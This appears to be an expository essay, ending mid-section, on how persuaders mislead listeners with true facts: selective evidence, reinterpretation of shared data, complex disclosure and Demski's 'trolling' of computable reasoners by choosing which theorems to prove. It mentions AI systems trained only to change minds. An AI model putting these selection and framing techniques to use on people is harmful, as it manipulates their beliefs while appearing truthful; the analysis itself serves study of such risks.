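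One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, which records who collected this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved only in the survey of executives, and the fourth says he doesn't know. The land experiments therefore look safer to rely on than the survey's 52% figure.

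The buyer's plans were private, so these experiments don't directly test a computational advantage. The chess beginner can see the whole board, but she is in much the same position as the sellers, because the answer she got is true and she can't work out what it leaves out. Checking the answer won't help her. She should notice that the master answered a different question, and ask again for a yes or no. This takes no skill at chess, and a master who won't lie must then answer truthfully or refuse.

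### One-sided selection

The essay *A Rational Argument* describes an imaginary campaign manager who wants to build a perfectly rational case that his candidate would make the best mayor. He plans to use only true and relevant facts. It argues that he can't succeed, because he chose the conclusion in advance. Some writers on rationality call such a person a clever arguer.

Suppose a promoter studies a company's published accounts and finds twelve independent signs of whether it is healthy or failing. Six are twice as probable if the company is healthy as if it is failing, and the other six are twice as probable if it is failing. Together, the twelve leave the odds unchanged, but the promoter presents only the six good signs. A listener who starts with even odds and doesn't allow for this selection would double the odds six times, to 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98% that the company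 is healthy.

She can check all six signs against the accounts and find them correct and relevant. Unlike a palter, none of them has to imply anything false. To expose the selection, she could ask the promoter for the strongest points against the company, or ask someone who profits if the shares fall to study the same accounts. She could also ask whether a determined promoter could find six good signs in any company's accounts, because if so, she learns almost nothing from hearing six.

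### Two advisers with the same proof

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, so a valid argument seems an unlikely way to manipulate someone.

Two financial advisers have the same client, who plans to get rich at roulette by doubling her stake after every loss. Each shows her the same valid proof that the plan will fail. Every dollar she bets on an American wheel loses about 5.3 cents on average, so she loses on average however she varies the stakes. Ruth shows her the proof because it is true and matters to her decision. Max wants her savings in his own fund, and he shows her the proof because he has noticed that clients who see it tend to hand their savings over. He would have used a bad argument if it worked better.

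*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

On the simplest bypassing account, manipulation avoids the target's reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Neither adviser does this, because the proof works only if the client follows it. On a popular variant, manipulation is hidden influence. The proof is in plain view but Max's motive isn't, so if hidden motives count, Max manipulates the client and Ruth doesn't. But Max could then stop being a manipulator just by announcing his motive. Guilt trips and nagging also seem manipulative even when everyone can see what is going on. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence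 makes it depend on whether the victim notices, when it should depend on what the manipulator does.

On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. In Claudia Mills's version, the manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Trickery accounts fit the misleading arguments above quite well. The chess master wants the beginner to believe something false, and the promoter wants the listener to pay too much attention to the good signs, which Noggle also counts as a fault in his early account. But a mathematician who sincerely believed in Pólya's pattern could give the same examples as the persuader without manipulating anyone, at least on Mills's view.

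But trickery accounts don't distinguish between the two advisers. The proof is valid, and it gives the client a good reason to avoid roulette. Max may also have encouraged her to think he is impartial, but then the trick is in that impression, not the proof.

Pressure accounts cover cases such as a patient who takes a drug mainly because her doctor would be upset if she refused. Neither adviser puts this kind of pressure on the client. Max would if he handed her a 400-page proof and demanded a decision by evening, but the pressure would come from the deadline. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, so their accounts don't need to cover Max.

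Klenk's account does separate Max from Ruth. On this view, someone manipulates a person if they try to get her to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Max disregards this and Ruth doesn't, so only Max is a manipulator. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because manipulators often plan very carefully. Someone is indifferent in this sense if they didn't choose their method in order to reveal reasons.

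This version doesn't require conscious intention. Klenk applies it to recommender systems that select whatever keeps people watching. By the same reasoning, an AI system trained only to change people's minds would be manipulating them even when it gave them a valid proof.

An obvious objection is that this would make much of ordinary commerce manipulation, since few sellers choose their pitch in order to reveal a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this but replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. The reply is consistent, but then calling Max a manipulator doesn't settle whether the client has a legitimate complaint.

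### Whether a valid argument respects the listener

A defender of Max could say that he treated the client as one should treat a rational person. He gave her an argument that she could check and was free to reject if a step failed. She now believes something true for a reason that supports it. Ruth gave her nothing more. If respecting people means reasoning with them, as philosophers in Kant's tradition often say, it is hard to see what Max failed to do.

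Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that sound arguments can be used to manipulate. He starts from Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and care whether a reason works rather than whether it is good. Mills concluded that manipulators offer bad reasons. Gorin points out that good reasons can also work, and that someone who cares only about the effect will use whichever kind does.

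In one of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she would lose if she said so. She adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues for them all persuasively, and wins. She then pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated them even if all the popular positions were correct. In another case, a man stands to inherit from a cousin who believes life would not be worth living without God. He finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to his cousin, hoping they will lead to the cousin's suicide. A philosophy teacher might present the same arguments innocently.

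Massimo Renzo argues that such cases are wrong because the manipulator takes over the victim's ability to respond to reasons and uses it for the manipulator's own ends. On this view, the victim's good reasoning does not excuse the manipulator, since the plan depended on it.

The defence of Max seems strong for a single proof that bears directly on the client's plan. It is much weaker for the promoter with twelve signs to choose from. His listener may reason well about each sign she hears, but he has largely decided what she will conclude by choosing which signs to mention. A persuader with a greater computational advantage has more valid arguments to choose from, and so can lead a listener to a wider range of conclusions.

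The client can't tell Ruth from Max by studying the proof, because both give her the same one. They differ in what they would have done if the proof had been invalid, or if it had favoured roulette. Their past advice may not reveal this difference either, as another of Gorin's cases shows. Someone plans to tell an enormous lie in two months. To earn the victim's trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily verify. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin holds that he was manipulating her all along, even though she would have found only good advice in his record.

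## Choosing and interpreting public facts to change a belief

A promoter might list six good signs about a company and leave out six bad ones from the same accounts. With only twelve signs to check, the listener might well find the bad ones herself. But a large body of data contains far more patterns than anyone can examine, and a persuader who can search more of them than the listener can has more true claims to choose from. The persuader can also offer a new interpretation of facts the listener already knows well.

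### Learning without new facts

*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) studies people who notice a pattern in what they already know. In its example, Ann thinks Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name a war between two democracies. She suggests the War of 1812 between England and the United States. Bob tells her to leave out colonial wars, and she can't think of another. She decides Russia may not be so dangerous.

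Ann already knew which wars had happened and what kinds of government the countries had, without Bob telling her. But she probably sorted wars by date and place, so she never noticed the pattern.

Bob could easily mislead her this way. The pattern concerns pairs of democracies, so it applies to Russia only if Russia is a democracy, which Ann doesn't question. He also narrowed the rule to exclude the one exception she found. Aragones and colleagues note that leaving out everything before the First World War would also exclude the Boer War, but would make the rule less general. A persuader who can try many such restrictions can pick the one that makes its preferred pattern look cleanest.

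The paper illustrates how hard patterns can be to find with the example of an economist who has data on 100 characteristics of various economies and wants the 13 that together best predict growth. There are about 7 × 10^15 ways to choose 13 from 100, so a computer that tested ten million combinations a second would need more than 22 years. A persuader with a thousand such computers would finish in just over a week. But finding the best 26 of 200 characteristics would take the thousand computers about 10^15 years.

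Some methods avoid testing every combination, but none is known to be fast in every case. R², the usual measure of how well a set of variables predicts an outcome, is the share of the outcome's variation that they account for. Aragones and colleagues prove that for any target R² above zero, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of k variables reaches it. This means that a method that solved every case of this problem quickly could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. But once somebody names the 13 characteristics, the economist can check them with a single regression.

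The theorem is about exact answers in the worst case. The paper leaves open whether good approximate answers are easy to find, and it treats regression only as an idealized model of how ordinary people look for patterns. Still, it plausibly explains how people with the same facts end up disagreeing. They may notice different patterns, or differ in how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler rule. People also tend to improve a rule through small changes, so those who start from different rules can still hold very different rules after a long search. A persuader who supplies the first rule may therefore influence which rule the listener ends up with.

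A pattern can also be a coincidence. Suppose the data cover 20 countries and 100 characteristics that have nothing to do with growth or with each other. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them accounts for 31% or more of the variation in growth. If a persuader reports only that one, the listener can reproduce the result exactly, but she can't judge how strong the evidence is without knowing how many others the persuader tried.

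### Choosing which facts to mention

In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers whether a persuader who has a collection of true facts could raise a listener's belief in a claim above a chosen level by presenting some selection of them.

For example, suppose one of the thirteen people at a country house has stolen a painting. They are three guests, three cooks, three waiters, three cleaners and a night porter, and the listener thinks each is equally likely to be the thief. Both parties have the police file, which contains three photographs of the ballroom. The photographs were taken from different angles at the moment of the theft, so everyone in them is innocent. The first shows the cooks, the waiters and one guest. The second shows the waiters, the cleaners and another guest. The third shows the cooks, the cleaners and the last guest. The persuader wants the listener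 to believe that a guest did it.

| Photographs the listener considers | Remaining suspects | Probability that a guest did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 guests, 9 team members, the porter | 23% |
| First | 2 guests, 3 cleaners, the porter | 33% |
| First and second | 1 guest, the porter | 50% |
| All three | The porter | 0% |

Together, the photographs prove that the porter did it. But any one photograph alone makes the guests look guiltier, and any two make the guests look even guiltier.

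With three photographs, the persuader can see at once that it should show two. For larger collections, Wojtowicz argues that choosing which photographs to show is NP-complete. The persuader may have to search a very large number of combinations, while the listener only has to cross off the people she sees.

The theorem is correct, but its proof contains a mistake. The proof relies on the exact cover problem, which here means deciding whether some selection of photographs shows every team exactly once. The proof treats a selection as having no overlaps if no team appears in all of its photographs, but a team that appears in only two of them is already an overlap. The three photographs above are a counterexample. No team is in all three and every team is in at least one, so they would qualify as an exact cover under the proof's criterion. But each team appears twice, and no other selection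 shows every team exactly once either.

A related problem, set cover, gives a valid proof. It asks whether k or fewer sets from a collection of n are enough to cover every item on a list, and it is a standard NP-complete problem. Any set cover problem with k less than n translates into a theft:

1. Each item becomes a team of n staff. There are also n guests and one porter.
2. Each set becomes a photograph, which shows the teams in that set and one guest who is in no other photograph. The porter is in none of them.
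3. If the persuader shows j photographs that clear every team, the remaining suspects are n − j guests and the porter. The odds that a guest did it are n − j to 1.
4. If even one team remains under suspicion, there are at least n + 1 staff suspects and at most n guests, so the odds are below even.
5. The persuader can therefore reach odds of n − k to 1, which is a probability of (n − k)/(n − k + 1), exactly when k or fewer photographs clear every team.

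A fast way to choose photographs would therefore be a fast way to solve set cover.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the listener considers only the facts the persuader mentions. In every theft constructed in this proof, the full file clears all the guests, so a listener who read it all would know the persuader's claim was false. In Wojtowicz's formal model, the facts are private to the persuader, so the assumption is natural. The paper then extends the result to public information by treating each selection of facts as a way to frame that information. The listener then has every photograph but reasons as if she had never seen the ones the persuader doesn't mention. That is believable if the file contains ten thousand photographs, but not if it contains three. The model also leaves out anything she might infer from the persuader's choice of facts.

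Checking is quick in this model partly because there are few enough possibilities to list. A listener considering 300 separate yes-or-no questions about the world has 2^300 possible combinations of answers, and she might struggle to work out what even a short selection of facts implies.

A hard search does little to protect the listener from persuaders who can't complete it, because a persuader rarely needs the best selection. Suppose the file has 300 photographs and the house has 100 teams, built as in the proof, and the best selection clears every team with ten photographs. Finding those ten may be infeasible. But if the persuader keeps adding whichever photograph clears the most remaining teams, it will need at most 51 to clear them all, by a standard result on set cover. The listener will then be 99.6% sure that a guest did it, instead of 99.7% with the best selection.

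Other cases need no search. The promoter's twelve signs are independent, so each points the same way whatever the others are, and he can just mention the good ones. Selection becomes hard when each fact changes what the others mean. Wojtowicz suggests that this difficulty helps explain why litigation and political communication need so much skilled labour. If so, machines that make the search easier should also lower the cost of persuasion.

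*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies a listener who does allow for how the persuader chooses what to show. The persuader has private information, like a prosecutor who decides what evidence to show a judge. If the prosecutor commits in advance to a rule for what to show in each situation, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be infeasible, assuming that P and NP differ. If neither side commits, a fast algorithm finds an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. The computational difficulty of persuasion therefore depends on what each side can commit to as well as on the number of facts.

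### Interpretations made to fit

A persuader can also change what the listener takes the facts to mean without hiding any of them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of Pat, who is considering investing in a managed fund that had high returns last year. He believes that 20% of such funds are good, and that in any year a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns and a bad fund has a 25% chance. Under these beliefs, the probability of high returns was 35% (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8), and seeing them raises his estimate of the probability that the fund is good to 43%. He will invest if that estimate reaches 50%.

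A broker who wants Pat to invest can propose a different account of what last year's returns show, though she can't alter the returns themselves. In the model, Pat adopts her account if it gives the data at least as high a probability as his own does. Suppose she says that good funds always have high returns and bad funds never do. He rejects this because it gives the high returns a probability of only 20%, compared with 35% on his own account. If she says instead that bad funds have high returns 18.75% of the time, the probability rises to 35% and he accepts. His belief that the fund is good then rises to 57%, and he invests.

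No account that he would accept could take him higher than this. The reason is as follows:

1. On the broker's account, Pat's new belief is his prior × P(high returns | good fund) / P(high returns).
2. P(high returns | good fund) is at most 1, so the new belief is at most his prior divided by the probability that the broker's account gives the data.
3. Pat accepts her account only if that probability is at least as high as the one his own account gives.
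4. His new belief is therefore at most his prior divided by the probability that his own account gave the data.

For Pat the ceiling is 0.2/0.35, or 57%. If the high returns had been 40% likely under his own account, the ceiling would have been 50%. If he had initially thought that only 10% of funds were good, the ceiling would have been 33%, and the broker could not have persuaded him to invest.

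The ceiling does little to protect listeners who did not expect the data. In a variant of the example, the fund has very high returns, which had a probability of only 7% under Pat's account. Dividing 0.2 by 0.07 gives more than 1, so there is no ceiling, and the broker can convince Pat that the fund is certainly good.

Most long records are surprising in this sense. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, so whichever one occurs had a probability of about 0.1%. The probability the listener gives to any belief can then rise to at most 1,024 times its prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough data that is open to interpretation, a persuader can produce any belief that the rest of the evidence doesn't rule out, provided the listener will consider any interpretation. Data that she will interpret in only one way narrow the range of beliefs he can produce.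 More shared facts can therefore make the listener easier to mislead if those facts are ambiguous.

A persuader can convince a listener of a false interpretation even when she starts with the true one. For example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and correctly assumes that the entrepreneur's rate never changes. She estimates that the sixth company has a 57% chance of success. The persuader tells her that the entrepreneur's success rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises her estimate to 80%. The false account also fits the record better, because the record has a probability of 8.3% under that account and 1.7% under the true one.

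If the investor were open to any interpretation, the persuader could raise her estimate of the success rate to 99%. Under the true account, the record had a probability of 1/60, so her belief in any range of success rates can grow as much as 60-fold. That is enough to put all her belief on the top sixtieth of possible rates.

The investor goes wrong because she doesn't ask how many stories the persuader could have told. The change could have come at any of four points between the five companies, and the persuader picked the one that fitted best. If she had decided beforehand that a change was as likely as not, and that all four points were equally likely, she would have averaged over the possibilities and reached 70%.

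Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't do this. They compare the listener to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but couldn't have come up with it. They also assume that she ignores the persuader's motives, but report that their main results still hold, in weaker form, if she is more sceptical or averages over the interpretations she hears.

### Competing persuaders

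Suppose one persuader wants the investor to back the entrepreneur, another wants her not to, and she will consider any interpretation. In this model's only equilibrium, she ignores the record and returns to her starting estimate of 50%, so hearing from both persuaders doesn't lead her to the truth.

This happens because an interpretation that fits the data better also changes beliefs less, since unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Whenever one persuader has moved the investor above 50%, the other can win her over with an interpretation that fits better and leaves her slightly below 50%. The first can then win her back with one that fits better still and leaves her slightly above 50%. The contest stops only when one of them offers an interpretation under which the record was inevitable whatever the entrepreneur's success rate, which fits the data perfectly and leaves her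 original belief unchanged.

The investor's belief of 50% is much closer to the right answer of 57% than the 99% a single persuader led her to, but she has learned nothing from the record.

In this model, an adviser who refuses to give false explanations, even for true conclusions, is at a serious disadvantage. If the second adviser offers the true interpretation, which leads to an estimate of 57%, the first can still raise the investor's estimate to 99%. If the second adviser instead offers a false interpretation that leads to the same 57% but fits the record 29 times better, the first can raise her estimate no higher than 76%.

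A persuader who has to say the same thing to everyone is more constrained. Suppose the broker also wants to persuade Oscar, who thinks that 40% of funds are good and that high returns occur in 64% of good funds and 64% of bad ones. She could persuade either man in private. But high returns don't surprise Oscar, so he will only accept an account that makes them common, even among bad funds. Any such account leaves Pat at 38% or less, below the 43% he reached by himself. A persuader that can send each listener a different private message avoids this problem.

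### An experiment with identical information

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on 180 pairs of online participants. In each of ten rounds, an adviser and an investor saw whether a made-up company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success could have changed only then. Neither knew when the change had happened or what the chance of success was before and after it.

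The adviser sent the investor a story with three parts: the year of the change, the old chance of success and the new one. The investor then estimated the new chance of success, and a more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of winning a £3.75 bonus. A third of the advisers were more likely to win a bonus if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. The investors knew these proportions and that the adviser had no extra information about the company, but not which kind of adviser they had.

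The advisers still influenced them. Investors whose advisers wanted a high estimate gave answers 4.0 percentage points higher than investors with neutral advisers, and those whose advisers wanted a low estimate gave answers 5.6 points lower. In a separate version where the advisers knew the truth about the company, the differences were 5.1 and 6.4 points.

Advisers also shaped their explanations to fit the record. Those who wanted a high estimate put the chance of success under the new chief executive about 12 points higher than neutral advisers did, and the chance under the old one about 5 points lower. If an adviser moves the date of the change so that more of the good years fall under the new chief executive, the old one has to look worse.

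To test whether fit mattered, Barron and Fries added a computer adviser and had investors choose between its story and the human adviser's. The computer always stated the true new chance of success, but the rest of its story either fitted the record as well as possible or was random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the computer's story fitted the record well. In one round, the computer's whole story was true, and investors chose the human's story 49% of the time. That result is less worrying given that a third of the human advisers were trying to help and that the true story often isn't the one that best fits ten years of chance results.

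Barron and Fries tested three measures meant to protect investors, and the measures failed on average. When advisers had a reason to mislead, the average investor's estimate was 15.3 points from the truth. The advisers knew the truth, so the results may not carry over to cases where both parties have the same information.

- Telling investors what their adviser stood to gain reduced the error by 0.7 points.
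- Asking investors to work out their own explanation first increased it by 0.5 points.
- Hiding the company's record from the adviser reduced it by 0.1 points.

None of these changes was statistically significant. Disclosure did make investors more sceptical, but about 30% of the stories from advisers with a reason to mislead were true. Investors who discounted everything such advisers said seem to have done better when the adviser lied but worse when the adviser was honest.

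The experiment shows that people can influence each other's reading of shared facts even when neither has an obvious computational advantage. A stronger reasoner could probably have more influence than the experiment found. An adviser had 71,407 possible stories to choose from, few enough for an ordinary computer to check them all, but the participants had to rely on judgment.

### Truthful reports that are hard to read

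A persuader who must disclose a fact can still choose a form that makes it hard to work out. For example, instead of stating the total cost of a loan, a lender might list a dozen fees and the conditions under which each applies. If the list determines the total, the lender no longer has private information about the cost. It has only a computational advantage, which may be nearly as useful.

In a laboratory experiment described in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), one participant had to report private information truthfully to another but could decide how complex to make the report. The senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and they benefited because the receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing these reports.

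The receivers may have been naive about why senders choose complexity, or they may have overrated their ability to understand complex reports. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* allows for both explanations. In the first version, Jin and colleagues favoured the second explanation, overconfidence, because receivers' stated beliefs suggested that they understood the senders' motives. If that is right, these receivers would learn little from a warning that complicated reports often hide bad news, and would do better to insist on a simple report.

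## Moving a belief by choosing which theorems to prove

A persuader can push a listener's belief in an unsettled mathematical statement up or down as far as it likes, short of certainty, by choosing which theorems to prove and in what order. This works even though every theorem is true and the listener can check each proof. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, called this trolling, and in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) he proved that it works on a broad class of listeners.

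The statements in question are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms, a refutable statement is one whose negation follows, and an undecidable statement is neither. The simplest version of the result makes three assumptions about the listener:

- A program can compute her probabilities.
- She makes no mistakes in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". If she is sure of "A or B" and of "not A", she is sure of B.
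- When someone proves a theorem, she updates on it with the usual odds rule.

She is already better at logic than any human being. She just can't see everything that follows from the axioms.

### Surprising consequences count against a statement

The axiom of choice is an assumption about infinite collections that most mathematicians accept. It implies that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size, a result called the Banach–Tarski paradox. Demski notes that learning this may lower someone's belief in the axiom. Suppose a student gives the axiom even odds and thinks there is only a 10% chance that such a cutting exists if the axiom is true. When she sees the proof that the axiom implies the cutting, her odds on the axiom should fall to 1 to 10.

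The same arithmetic applies to any two statements x and t:

1. If x is true, "x implies t" is true exactly when t is. Its probability is then P(t | x).
2. If x is false, "x implies t" is automatically true, because logicians count an implication as true whenever its first part is false. Its probability is then 1.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore P(t | x), and a proof of "x implies t" multiplies the listener's odds on x by that amount.

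To lower her belief in x, the persuader needs a statement t that she doubts and that x implies. It can pick any theorem she doubts. Because a theorem is true whether or not x is, "x implies t" is true for every x, even one unrelated to t.

### There is always a theorem she doubts

A very capable listener might seem safe because she is confident of every theorem the persuader could find. No computable listener is. The reason is that no program can sort theorems from refutable statements. Such a program would have to stop with an answer for every statement, with "yes" for all theorems and "no" for all refutable statements. (Either answer would do for an undecidable one.)

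1. Suppose such a program exists, and call it Sorter.
2. Write another program, Contrary, that runs Sorter on the statement "Contrary outputs 0". A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If Sorter answers yes, Contrary outputs 1. If Sorter answers no, Contrary outputs 0.
3. Once a program has stopped, Peano arithmetic can prove what it output by going through the run step by step.
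4. If Sorter answers yes, Contrary outputs 1, so the statement is refutable and the answer should have been no. If Sorter answers no, Contrary outputs 0, so the statement is a theorem and the answer should have been yes.

Now suppose that, assuming x, the listener gave every theorem a probability above 1/2. The negation of a refutable statement is a theorem, so she would give every refutable statement a probability below 1/2. A program could then sort the two kinds by computing her probabilities and comparing them with 1/2. Since no program can do this, there must be at least one theorem t for which P(t | x) is 1/2 or less. (If a program can only approximate her probabilities, the same argument works for any cutoff slightly above 1/2.)

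The persuader can find this theorem by listing theorems one at a time and computing the listener's probability for each. The search always succeeds eventually, but there is no general limit on how long it takes.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach a related conclusion from the philosophy of science. They prove that no computable probability function can obey the laws of probability and give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Their best alternative is a function that a program approaches in the limit, but there is no way to tell at any stage how close the program has come. They consider this useless in practice and leave open how a computable function could learn logic sensibly.

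### Ten steps down and ten steps up

Given such a theorem t, the persuader proves "x implies t", and the listener's odds on x fall by at least half. Her updated beliefs still meet all the assumptions, so another theorem will halve the odds again. After ten such proofs, even odds fall to 1 to 1,024 or lower. The persuader could also combine the ten theorems into one and get the same result with a single proof.

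To raise her belief in x, the persuader applies the same method to "not x". It finds a theorem t whose probability, by her estimate, is at most 1/2 given that x is false, and proves "not x implies t". This at least doubles her odds on x. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* credits this version of the argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

The method works only if the listener is still unsure about x, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and gives no theorem a probability of zero, because she couldn't update on something she had ruled out. A persuader who wants to change direction later must also avoid any t that the listener considers impossible if x is true. Proving "x implies t" for such a t would take her odds on x to zero, and no later proof could raise them.

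The statement x doesn't have to be undecidable. The persuader may already have a proof of x, withhold it, and use other theorems to make the listener almost certain that x is false. She will correct her belief if she ever sees the proof, but until then there is no limit to how wrong she can be.

To see where she goes wrong, suppose she assigns probability 1/2 to x, and probability 1/2 to t whether or not x is true.

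| What she has learned | Probability of x |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| "x implies t" | 1/3 |
| "x implies t", then t itself | 1/2 |

The persuader knew that t was true but told her only the weaker statement "x implies t". If it had simply proved t, her belief in x wouldn't have moved, and if she learns t afterwards, the change in her belief is undone. A persuader who proves "x implies t" by first proving t therefore risks revealing t to a listener who reads every line. In the theorem, she updates only on the final statement, like someone who lets software check the proof and reads only the conclusion. She also infers nothing from the persuader's choice of statement, although that choice is hard to model properly, as Demski argued in 2020.

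She could block the trick in the example by insisting that anyone who proves "x implies t" also settles "not x implies t", since the two statements together amount to t. This would not block every kind of trolling, because she might think that t itself counts against x.

### Updating on the existence of a proof

Demski was mainly interested in a listener who updates on the fact that a statement is provable, rather than on the statement itself. The hope was that such a listener would approve in advance of how she would respond to proofs. Her beliefs follow a logic of provability called GLS, in which anything provable is true. She can still be trolled, though it takes slightly more steps. A statement is irrefutable if the axioms don't refute it.

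1. By a similar sorting argument, there is a theorem t that she gives at most a 1/2 chance of being irrefutable, assuming that x is irrefutable.
2. The persuader proves "x implies t". If x is irrefutable, t must be irrefutable too, because a refutation of t would now give a refutation of x. The news therefore had a probability of at most 1/2 if x is irrefutable.
3. If x is refutable, "x implies t" is provable in any case, so the news had a probability of 1.
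4. Her odds that x is irrefutable fall by at least half. A true statement can't be refutable, so her probability for x is never higher than her probability that x is irrefutable, and repeating the trick drives both down.

The conditions are a little stricter here. The persuader can lower her belief in x without limit only if she is unsure whether x is refutable, and can raise it without limit only if she is unsure whether x is provable. But Demski proves that some undecidable statements meet both conditions however many theorems she sees, so the persuader can keep swinging her belief in them between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

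### A troll that follows a fixed list

So far the persuader has needed a copy of the listener's program to find out which theorems she doubts. In May 2016 Demski showed that the persuader doesn't need this copy. It only has to go through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in some order, y₁, y₂, y₃, …, and prove "x implies y₁", then "x implies y₂", and so on.

In the simpler setting, where she updates on the theorems themselves, there is a short argument for this. The first n of these statements together amount to "x implies that y₁ to yₙ are all true". They multiply her odds on x by the probability that she originally gave to all n theorems together, assuming x. This number can't rise as n grows. Suppose that it levelled off at some value L above zero:

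1. At some point on the list, say after k theorems, the number is less than 2L.
2. However many more theorems the persuader goes through, the number never falls below L. So given x and the first k theorems, any group of later theorems has a probability of more than 1/2 of being true together.
3. Every single theorem then has a probability above 1/2, given x and the first k theorems.
4. This contradicts the sorting argument, which applies to "x and y₁ and ... and yₖ" as well as to x alone.

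The number must therefore fall to zero, and her odds on x fall too. The same list works on every computable listener who meets the conditions, even one with far more computing power than the persuader.

A listener who notices what the persuader is doing can learn to expect each theorem before it comes, but not fast enough to protect her belief in x. Suppose that, assuming x, she gives the first theorem a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on. The product of the first n of these numbers is 1/(n + 1), so after 1,023 theorems her odds on x have still fallen by a factor of 1,024. If her probabilities instead went 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product would never fall below 1/2, so her odds would always stay above half their starting value. But Demski's result implies that no computable listener can keep learning that fast through the whole list.

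Her one defence is to know the theorems already. If she has proved y before the persuader gets to it, she learns nothing from hearing "x implies y". This protects her only if she proves theorems in an order that doesn't depend on the persuader. If she rushes to check whatever she expects the persuader to bring up next, it still decides what she learns.

### Nobody has to be doing it on purpose

Demski worried more about listeners who do this to themselves than about hostile persuaders. A reasoner working alone still has to prove theorems in some order, and a bad order can mislead her just as a persuader can. For example, a mathematician who dislikes a conjecture might spend a year deriving its strangest consequences, each of which makes the conjecture look less likely. If she had spent the year on the consequences of its negation, she might now believe the conjecture.

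The weakness therefore comes from the listener's incomplete reasoning, and even a persuader with no computational advantage can expose it. An ideal reasoner is immune because no theorem can surprise her. More computing power makes a bounded reasoner confident of more theorems, but not all of them. A persuader with a computational advantage can find the most damaging theorems sooner and choose which way to move the listener's belief.

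### A listener who can't be trolled

Demski left open whether a computable listener could avoid trolling by updating on more than the theorems. Sam Eisenstat found a way to do this, which Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

This listener imagines that someone is announcing true statements drawn at random. The imagined speaker draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence a probability above zero, and discards any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. Her probability for x is the probability that x appears somewhere in this endless sequence. When someone proves a theorem, she treats it as the next sentence in the sequence, so after five proofs she has updated on the first five sentences and their order. A program can compute her beliefs to any accuracy.

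Suppose x and "not x" each have a 1% chance of coming up in any draw. However many theorems the persuader has proved, either one could come up in the next draw unless those theorems already rule it out. Her belief in x therefore stays between 1% and 99% unless the theorems already settle whether x is true.

The floor holds because she doesn't treat an announcement as evidence about what the process will draw later. In her model, each draw depends only on the sentences already announced. Hearing "x implies t" affects x only because x is now ruled out if the process draws "not t" first. The total probability of all such cases is limited.

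For example, suppose the persuader has a supply of theorems t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. Each of them has a 1% chance of coming up in any draw, as does its negation, and compound sentences are too rare to matter. This is what happens to her belief in x as the persuader proves "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on, compared with that of a listener who starts with the same probabilities but updates in the ordinary way:

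| Implications proved | Ordinary listener | Eisenstat's listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

Each theorem and its negation take up 2% of the draws, so there is room for at most 48 such theorems. Proving all of them would bring her belief down to about 2%. If the theorems were rarer, the persuader could prove more of them, but it could never bring her belief below 1%.

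Eisenstat's listener also settles down eventually, and her final belief doesn't depend on the order of the proofs. This is clear for any statement that the proofs decide. For a statement x that they never decide, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of sentences, including x, that covers all but 0.01% of the draws. Since x has a 1% chance of coming up in each draw, a sentence from outside the set comes up before x less than 1% of the time.
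2. A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of true and false. After some point, the persuader has ruled out all the combinations that it is ever going to rule out.
3. From then on, only sentences outside the set can make a difference, and they can move her belief in x by only about a percentage point. A larger set gives a tighter limit.
4. The combinations that the persuader eventually rules out depend on which statements it proves, and not on their order.

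If the persuader eventually proves every theorem, her beliefs also end up fully consistent, with a probability of 1 for each theorem.

### What this protection costs

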